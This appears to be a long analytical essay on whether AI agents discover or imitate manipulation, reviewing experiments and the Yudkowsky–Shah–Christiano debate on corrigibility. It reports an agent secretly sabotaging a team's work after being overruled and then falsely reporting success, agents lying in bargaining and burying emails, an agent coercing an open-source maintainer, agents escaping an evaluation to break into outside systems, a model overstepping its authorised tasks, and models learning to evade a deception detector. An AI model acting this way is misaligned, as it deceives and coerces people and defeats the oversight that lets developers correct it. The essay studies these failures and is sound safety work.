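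Their bargaining task comes closest to the test proposed for the factory agent, which was to change one fact and see whether the lying stops. Two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. If the true values are 1 and 100 and both are honest, the first agent gets about 1 token. If it falsely claims 100, it gets 50. Zaman and colleagues told the agents what penalty to expect for a false claim, and in some scenarios made it so large that an agent could never gain by lying. In those scenarios, the rate of lying fell almost to zero for the five models that write out reasoning before they answer. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, doesn't, and its rate hardly changed.

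This is good evidence that some models consider the consequences when deciding whether to lie. It is weaker evidence that models can discover manipulation on their own, because exaggeration is an obvious tactic when claims determine shares, and human writing about haggling contains many examples of it. Some versions of the instructions also told the models that misrepresentation was legitimate.

Which model manipulated most depended heavily on the task. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean that the models always came in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative when selling products. With only six models, however, a single rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so there could still be moderate correlations between particular tasks.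 If the result holds, it is evidence against a general urge to manipulate, which the 2021 participant wanted to screen out. It would fit both a model that plans and a model with many separate habits, since neither needs such an urge.

Across the first five tasks, Zaman and colleagues noticed that instructions and incentives mattered most when models could misrepresent what they would do or act on a hidden motive, while task difficulty mattered most when models could distort facts. They then designed a sixth task and registered their predictions before running it. The model had to sort a product manager's email while under hidden pressure to bury messages on one topic, such as billing complaints. As predicted, instructions mattered much more than difficulty.

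The sixth task also gives some of the better evidence of agents that could have manipulated someone and didn't. Even when the instructions allowed them to suppress messages, Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost none and GPT-5.5 very few. The other four models, given the same permission, did so at rates from 0.25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.72 for Llama, after subtracting their ordinary sorting errors. Llama still suppressed messages at a rate of about 0.2 when explicitly forbidden to. Nobody measured whether the models realised they were being tested, so the honest ones may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

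The researchers conclude that describing an incentive in words has little effect unless it changes the actual payoff. Their own results only partly support this, because models in a selection committee task responded strongly to an incentive that was also just a sentence in the instructions.

### Agents in longer simulations

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) looked for failures in longer simulations of office work. In one, an AI agent belongs to a research team that plans to remove a model's ability to report on itself. The agent has already objected, and the project lead has overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran each of twelve models through this simulation 20 times.

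Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it, and concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced a file so that the procedure did nothing and reported that the job had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked detailed questions.

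This is closer to what Yudkowsky described than the blackmail scenarios are. The agent predicts how people will react to open resistance, decides against resisting openly for that reason, and finds a way to leave them with a false belief. Nobody had pointed out the file to it. But the scenario supplied the objection that the agent was defending, and Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. A model's written reasoning also may not show why it acted.

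Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although several of them often interfered openly and told the team. They had the same access and the same reason to object, so the opportunity alone wasn't enough to make a model act covertly. For any single model, 20 runs without covert action are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and different models might have acted covertly in another version.

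Agents have also put pressure on people outside such tests. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report on 122 runs includes an agent that used false identities to press an open-source maintainer. These cases don't show whether either agent predicted that pressure would work or behaved as angry contributors often do online.

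### The trouble with imitation

All the models in these experiments learned partly by imitating text that includes stories about AIs deceiving their makers. If a model manipulates someone without ever having been rewarded for it, it may have predicted that manipulation would work, or it may have imitated what a person or a fictional AI would do.

The explanations also overlap. A model that imitates a scheming character from a novel may still have to work out what the scheme requires in its own situation. Gemini's file replacement could be an example. Gemini could have copied the strategy of obeying in public and resisting in secret from novels, but it would have had to work out for itself how to apply it to that particular file.

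A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle whether it worked out the strategy or imitated it. A model can learn from stories to write "if I admit this, they will shut me down" just as it learns to write the lie that follows. The bargaining result is harder to explain as imitation, because the models responded to the size of a stated penalty. But people who haggle also stop lying when they stand to lose too much by it, and a good imitator would reproduce that.

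The blackmail results suggest that developers can't prevent manipulation just by not rewarding it, if Anthropic is right that its rewards weren't responsible. Whether models copy manipulation from text or work it out from facts about people matters less for that conclusion than for choosing a remedy. Better training text, which helped Anthropic, should help if models copy manipulation, but if they work it out, better text may make it rarer without removing the reason for it.

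### What a clean test would need

None of the experiments above shows whether a model discovered manipulation or imitated it from human text. The simulated planners in "How much an agent must know about people" use no human text and have only crude models of people, but their designers gave them a short list of possible actions or told them how people respond.

A cleaner test could start with a planner trained from scratch in a simulated factory or town. During training, it would see how simulated people respond to reports, but the software would let it send only true ones. It could then learn that urgent reports bring technicians sooner without ever gaining anything from a false one. The researchers would keep every training episode so that others could confirm that no false report was rewarded. They would also have to check the agent's practice inside its own world model, which could reinforce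 a lie just as real practice could.

For the test, the designers would stop all learning, allow false reports, and watch the agent's first attempt. Two comparisons would help identify planning. If the same agent stayed honest with its search switched off, the lie probably came from the search. If the agent stopped lying as soon as it learned that technicians now checked every report, it was responding to the predicted result. The designers would also need to avoid building the answer into the simulation, so one team could write the simulated people's behaviour while another built the agent without knowing what those people would fall for.

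Success would show that such a discovery is possible. To find out whether language models make it, researchers would need to change what the models read. They could train two copies of a model, one on ordinary text and one on text without manipulation, and test both in situations where lying helps and where it doesn't. Suppose the results looked like this, with invented figures:

| Training text | Lies when lying helps | Lies when it doesn't |
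|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 25% |
| Filtered | 17% | 2% |

Filtering has made lies rarer both when lying helps and when it doesn't, so much of the lying was imitation. But each model, filtered or not, lies 15 percentage points more often when lying helps. This would be evidence that the models work out when lying is useful. If the filtered model lied in 3% of cases where lying helped and 2% where it didn't, imitation would be the better explanation.

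The filtering would be extremely difficult, because a loose filter would miss subtle manipulation and a strict one would also remove much of the text the model needs to learn how people behave. A filtered model might stay honest only because it had not learned that blame makes officials hurry, so researchers would have to check separately that it could still predict how people respond to true messages. The Olmo models that Golechha and colleagues used would be a reasonable place to start, because their developers have published the whole training process and anyone with enough computing power can repeat it with different text.

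A cheaper test would use a model trained on ordinary text and place it in an invented society. Researchers could describe officials there who approve any request with a blue seal, because the seal normally means that a colleague has already checked it. The model would read only records of seals used honestly, then receive a task it could finish faster by using a false one. Its training text could not have taught it that blue seals win these officials' approval. But it would still have read about forged documents in general, so this test could show that a model finds a new way to exploit people, but not that it came up with the idea of exploiting them.

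## Whether training against manipulation lasts as agents improve

When developers catch an agent manipulating people, they can train it to stop. The participant in the 2021 chat expected this training to last if developers did it thoroughly. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky used an analogy from arithmetic to explain why he expected it to last only while the agent was weak.

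### Two plus two makes five

Suppose developers train a young AGI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts, then make it far more capable without any further training on sums. Yudkowsky thinks it would very probably work out that the answer is 4 in those contexts too, because this follows from the Peano axioms, the standard rules for whole numbers. In these axioms, S means "the number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Addition has two rules:

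a + 0 = a

a + Sb = S(a + b)

Using the second rule twice and then the first gives

SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0

which is 4, whatever the context. The AGI needs these rules, or something equivalent, for every other sum it does. The answer "5" is a patch that applies only where the trainers put it, so Yudkowsky expects the general method to generalise better.

Yudkowsky reasons about manipulation in the same way. Developers train the AGI against manipulation on tasks where it is too weak to fool them, so it learns only from examples that people could detect. He doubts that this training will extend to the undetectable kinds of manipulation that the AGI later finds with its general methods.

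### False beliefs and aversions

The analogy has an obvious weakness. An AGI that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will get things wrong, so it has a good reason to drop the belief as it improves. An agent that is averse to manipulating people isn't making a mistake. The factory agent, for example, stayed honest because its evaluation subtracted 30 units for a false report. A better world model could help it predict what a lie would gain, but no fact about technicians or machines could show that 30 was the wrong number. If Bostrom is right that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, a highly intelligent agent could also have this penalty.

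Whether the training lasts depends on what it changed. Suppose it made the agent honest by convincing it that technicians always discover lies. That belief is false, and the agent will lose it on learning that nobody checks reports at night. If training instead made the agent averse to misleading people, learning this will not make it less honest.

Even in arithmetic, a system can keep giving a wrong answer it was trained to give after it learns the right one. A mathematician who knows that "five" is wrong can still say it all evening in a party game that requires it, because she wants to play.

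Yudkowsky's argument can survive this objection, because an agent can be averse to manipulation only where it classes an act as manipulation. Suppose the factory agent's training taught it to recognise 99% of manipulative plans, and it misses the others independently. If its search turns up 10 such plans, the chance that it fails to recognise at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

With 1,000 plans, the chance is above 99.99%. The agent penalises the plans it recognises as manipulative, so one it doesn't recognise is likely to rank highest. Its aversion to manipulation is as strong as before, but it has far more chances to miss a manipulative plan.

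However, agents may get better at recognising manipulative plans as they get better at finding them. If the stronger agent fails to recognise only 1 manipulative plan in 10,000, the chance that it misses at least one of 1,000 such plans falls back to about 10%. So Yudkowsky has to show that agents' ability to find manipulative plans will improve faster than their ability to recognise them.

### What the ratings teach

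In November 2021, Yudkowsky discussed these questions with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in a conversation that MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. One of Yudkowsky's arguments strengthens the arithmetic analogy. When people rate an AI's behaviour, what makes the ratings high or low is a fact the AI can discover.

Suppose raters see 1,000 manipulative messages and notice the manipulation in 900. An agent that has learned "people mark down manipulation" will predict the wrong rating for the other 100, while one that has learned "people mark down the manipulation they notice" will predict all 1,000 correctly. As in the 2 + 2 example, the more accurate rule is the one the developers didn't want the agent to learn. Yudkowsky adds that if an agent tried manipulating its raters and got a higher rating, it could correctly conclude that manipulation was part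 of the objective it had been given.

This applies to an agent whose goal is to earn high ratings, or to do whatever the ratings measure. If Turner is right that agents mostly don't end up wanting reward, many agents won't have either goal. The agent would also have to find a pattern in what the raters miss, though Yudkowsky expects people's errors to be systematic.

Shah was less worried about this. He pointed out that an AGI would already understand the concepts people use when they rate things, because it would have read so much human text. He wouldn't be shocked if training connected those concepts to the agent's choices in the right way. On his view, developers only have to get the agent to care about an idea of manipulation it already has, rather than teach it the idea from labelled examples.

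### Why skill might outlast restraint

Yudkowsky told Shah, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." Corrigibility is roughly an agent's tendency to let people correct it. Carey and Everitt describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, so an agent that manipulates its overseer isn't corrigible.

Soares, who took part in the same conversation, gave a reason to expect this difference. Clear thinking about how to get results helps with every hard problem, so training constantly exercises that ability. The values that developers want are not part of most problems, have no simple boundary, and affect training much less directly. For example, an agent that designs a bridge badly will learn of its mistake when the bridge fails, but lying to get the bridge approved does not affect whether it stands.

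Shah replied that text from the internet contains a lot about human values, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from those values. He also used a version of Yudkowsky's car analogy against him, arguing that nobody would accept that a robot trained to drive only blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, so we shouldn't assume that an agent that learned honesty on easy cases will be bad at it on hard ones.

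Yudkowsky again relied on human evolution. Our abilities now work far outside the conditions that produced them, but people didn't come to care about leaving as many descendants as possible, which natural selection favoured.

Evolution is only one example, and our ancestors had no way of knowing what it selected for. Developers can explain to a language model what honesty is and why it matters. In the blackmail experiments, examples of good behaviour worked much better when they came with reasons. But people have understood natural selection since the nineteenth century and still use contraception, so it is possible to understand what a training process favours without wanting it.

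Shah was not confident that training on human judgments in safe settings was safe, or that it was unsafe. He agreed with most of Yudkowsky's points as reasons nobody could guarantee safety, but he didn't think they made disaster nearly certain. He wondered whether Yudkowsky assumed the worst wherever nobody had proved otherwise, though he called this an uncharitable reading. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building rockets. The forces in a rocket are enormous compared with the strength of its materials, so an engineering mistake rarely makes the flight go better than planned.

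That comparison helps Yudkowsky only if training honest agents is like building rockets, which is what they disagreed about. Shah also thought many of the arguments he had heard were circular. When he asked why a capable agent would have a bad goal, people explained what a capable agent would do if it had one. He made a similar remark about the September chat. Almost the only technical claim he could find in it was that superintelligent planners would find ways to manipulate people, which he thought was plainly true if their goals were bad. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that such agents could discover manipulation, but Shah doubted that training would leave them with a reason to use it.

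### Christiano's basin

Paul Christiano, who has worked on training AI systems with human feedback, gave the most developed reason for optimism in *Corrigibility* (2017). He imagines an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include staying informed, being able to switch the agent off, and not being lied to. The agent would stop when the overseer pressed the off button because that is what the overseer wants, so it wouldn't need a special mechanism for each preference.

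For example, the agent might choose actions by predicting the answer to "how happy would you be if I did this?" If it is considering a message because the message would mislead the overseer, it can easily predict that the overseer would object. Christiano argues that judging whether someone is being misled is much easier than inventing a clever way to mislead them. Making that judgment should also get easier as agents improve. In the calculation above, he expects the agent's ability to recognize manipulation to keep up with its ability to find ways to manipulate.

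Christiano also thinks corrigibility can repair itself. An agent that only roughly understands what its overseer wants will still know that the overseer would like it to understand better. It will therefore help the overseer find its mistakes, and if it designs a successor, it will try to make that successor more faithful to the overseer. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents that start out corrigible enough tend to become more so. If an agent instead accepted correction only because it thought this served long-term values it shared with its overseer, even a slight difference in those values would make the two adversaries.

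A small model shows how this could work and where it could go wrong. Suppose that each time developers make an agent more capable, its errors about what they want grow by half. The developers then correct a share c of the errors. Over one round, the total changes by a factor of

1.5 × (1 − c)

so errors shrink only if c is more than one third. If the agent reports honestly on itself and the developers correct 60%, less than 8% of the original error remains after five rounds. If it gives them a misleading picture and they correct only 20%, the error grows to about two and a half times its original size.

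An error about manipulation is therefore worse than most. An agent with odd ideas about poetry can still help people correct them, but if its errors lead it to mislead its overseers, the overseers will correct fewer of its errors of every kind. An agent might stay within Christiano's basin despite large errors on most subjects, yet leave it because of a small error about manipulation.

An agent can also predict an objection without caring about it. Christiano assumes that his agent cares because it acts on the overseer's preferences, but training would have to make this true. He says that his argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and that the reliability of the agent's predictions elsewhere is a separate problem. He thinks the best approach to that problem is adversarial training, which means searching for cases where the agent fails and training on them. Setting aside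 situations unlike those in training is a large exception, because Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when an agent becomes capable enough to operate outside its training conditions.

### Whether an agent would keep its aversion

Christiano's approach requires the agent to want to stay correctable, not just to avoid certain acts. Commenters on Soares's essay about deception disagreed about whether avoiding such acts could develop into wanting to stay correctable.

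Someone who has burned a hand on a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Wanting to touch it makes touching it more likely, so the person may come to dislike the wanting as well. An AI that learned in a similar way might start by avoiding deception and end up preferring not to want to deceive anyone.

Another commenter objected that a stove is a single object, whereas deception takes endless forms. Developers can only punish the forms their checks detect, which might leave the agent with separate flinches and no general idea behind them. If the agent later investigated why it avoided certain thoughts, it might find that the flinches were slowing its work and look for ways to get past them.

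But this assumes that the work matters more to the agent than the aversion does. The reply was that an agent can care about two competing things and have no wish to give up either. Suppose it divides one unit of effort between output, which gets a share x, and honesty, which gets the rest, and scores the result as

log x + log(1 − x)

The best division is half and half, which scores −1.39. Putting 90% into output lowers the score to −2.41, and the score falls without limit as the share for honesty approaches zero. The agent would refuse to be changed into one that cared only about output, because the changed agent would do terribly by its present standard. So a very capable planner could have a stable aversion to dishonesty, though we can't conclude from this example that training would produce one.

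The commenters also disagreed about how hard it is for a model to learn what deception is. Language models write poetry although nobody can define it precisely, which suggests that they can learn a vague category. But mistakes about borderline cases matter much more with deception than with poetry, because an agent that doesn't count a half-truth as deception may tell it to thousands of people.

The stove example also suggests a practical problem with punishment. If an agent dislikes every thought connected with deception, it may avoid checking whether its own plans are deceptive, just as people avoid thinking about why a favourite project might fail. Developers might do better to reward an agent for finding and fixing the misleading parts of its plans. Even then, the outcome would be hard to predict, because people who find the same thing rewarding can feel differently about liking it. Nearly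 everyone likes ice cream, for example, but some wish they didn't.

### Failures that nobody can correct

If a prohibition starts to fail, developers can usually train the agent again. Yudkowsky argued that this eventually stops being possible, because developers can train an agent only where people would survive its failures. When Shah asked why developers couldn't label a superintelligent system's worst outputs as bad and train on the labels, Yudkowsky answered that the first such output would kill everyone who could label it.

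This is a serious argument about the most dangerous systems, but it doesn't apply to most manipulation. If an agent lies to a building inspector, everyone survives, and the developers can use the lie as a training example once they discover it.

Developers may not find out that an agent is manipulating people. Yudkowsky said that at very high levels of intelligence, hiding what you are doing is also a convergent instrumental strategy. An agent that gains by manipulating someone usually gains more if nobody notices. Developers who don't notice may even reinforce the manipulation by rating it as good.

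Hiding manipulation takes skill, however, so if an agent's abilities improve gradually, there should be a period in which it tries to manipulate people and they catch it.

### Early warnings

The 2021 participant's argument depended on such a period, and they thought developers were paying enough attention to see the signs. The participant accepted that surface patches might fail as Yudkowsky described, but argued that a system couldn't appear useful on complex problems without deep patches or a deep design from the start. They thought these would be imperfect but would prevent the worst outcomes in most cases.

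Developers have some commercial pressure to train against manipulation, since customers won't keep an assistant that constantly misleads them. But that pressure doesn't guarantee the depth the participant hoped for. A sales agent could be extremely useful to the company that runs it while misleading the company's customers, and the company might never ask how it got such good results.

Yudkowsky and the participant disagreed less about warnings than the chat suggests. When Shah asked him for a concrete story, Yudkowsky described a successor to MuZero that had played video games, solved puzzles and read an enormous amount of text. In the story, it came to understand that some of its problems involved the people who write text, and began making plans to affect them. It "started visibly talking at people and trying to manipulate them", which caused an enormous fuss at the company. The developers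 noticed this warning, but Yudkowsky expected that they couldn't fix the underlying problem. He thought the easy remedies would only make the signs disappear, while other companies got closer to building the same thing.

Shah said if he believed the problem was that hard, and if nobody had already agreed not to race, he would expect trouble too. He didn't believe it was that hard, partly because he thought people could learn something about systems they can't control by experimenting on systems they still can. Yudkowsky agreed that people learn something from early failures. His example was the researchers who planned in 1955 to make major progress on AI in one summer at Dartmouth College. They learned from failing that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but they didn't learn how to solve it.

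Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Soares listed three reasons why a weak AI might accept correction: it might be corrigible, it might be pursuing what it considers good and happen to agree with the correction, or it might be pursuing something else and have calculated that resisting would get it shut down. All three kinds of agent could pass the same test, so developers learn little from a pass about which kind they have. They learn even less when the agent suspects that it is being tested. Gemini wrote that it suspected this in more than half of its runs in the office simulation.

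### Training against a detector

Developers can try to get around this by looking inside the model. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks where the models could cheat by writing answers to fit the tests. A detector checked the models' internal activity for signs of deception, and training penalised any it found. A model trained this way either stayed honest or became deceptive in a way the detector missed.

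Training was most likely to produce honesty when the penalty was large and the model was also strongly discouraged from moving too far from its starting point. This is fairly good evidence for the participant's side, because it shows that penalising deception doesn't inevitably teach a model to hide it and that developers have some control over the result. It also supports part of Yudkowsky's warning, because under weaker settings the visible signs of deception could disappear while the deception continued. Some of the internal changes that defeated the detector happened with or without the penalty, so a detector that works today may not work after more training.

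The experiment bears only indirectly on the question about manipulation. The models misrepresented their code rather than planning to influence someone. The setting that helped keep them honest also limited how much they could change, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns agents that change a great deal.

### A model that stayed in the laboratory

A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 gives more direct evidence about whether developers notice. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and hadn't always reported its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone.

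This is roughly what the participant predicted. The company's own tests found the fault before release, and the company gave up a planned launch because of it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The published accounts all rely on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, which didn't name the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was.

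The same decision gives Yudkowsky some support. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, even though OpenAI was trying to improve both.

But the model may have overstepped because OpenAI's new training rewarded persistence too much, rather than because a patch failed as a general ability grew. The model had also improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. If the new training caused the overstepping, OpenAI can correct it with different training. Yudkowsky's thought experiment was about an agent that becomes more capable with no further training on the prohibition. Also, nothing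 in the published accounts suggests that the model manipulated anyone into giving it permission.

Developers have also sometimes noticed a problem too late to prevent harm. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although this wasn't manipulation, it shows that monitoring an agent during tests doesn't always stop it from affecting people outside them.

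OpenAI plans to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse. If the company finds and corrects a cause, and the improvement lasts through several more capable models without repeating the correction for each one, that would be good evidence for the participant's view. If each new model needs the same correction, Yudkowsky's account of patches will look more plausible, though developers might still keep up as long as they can see what needs correcting.
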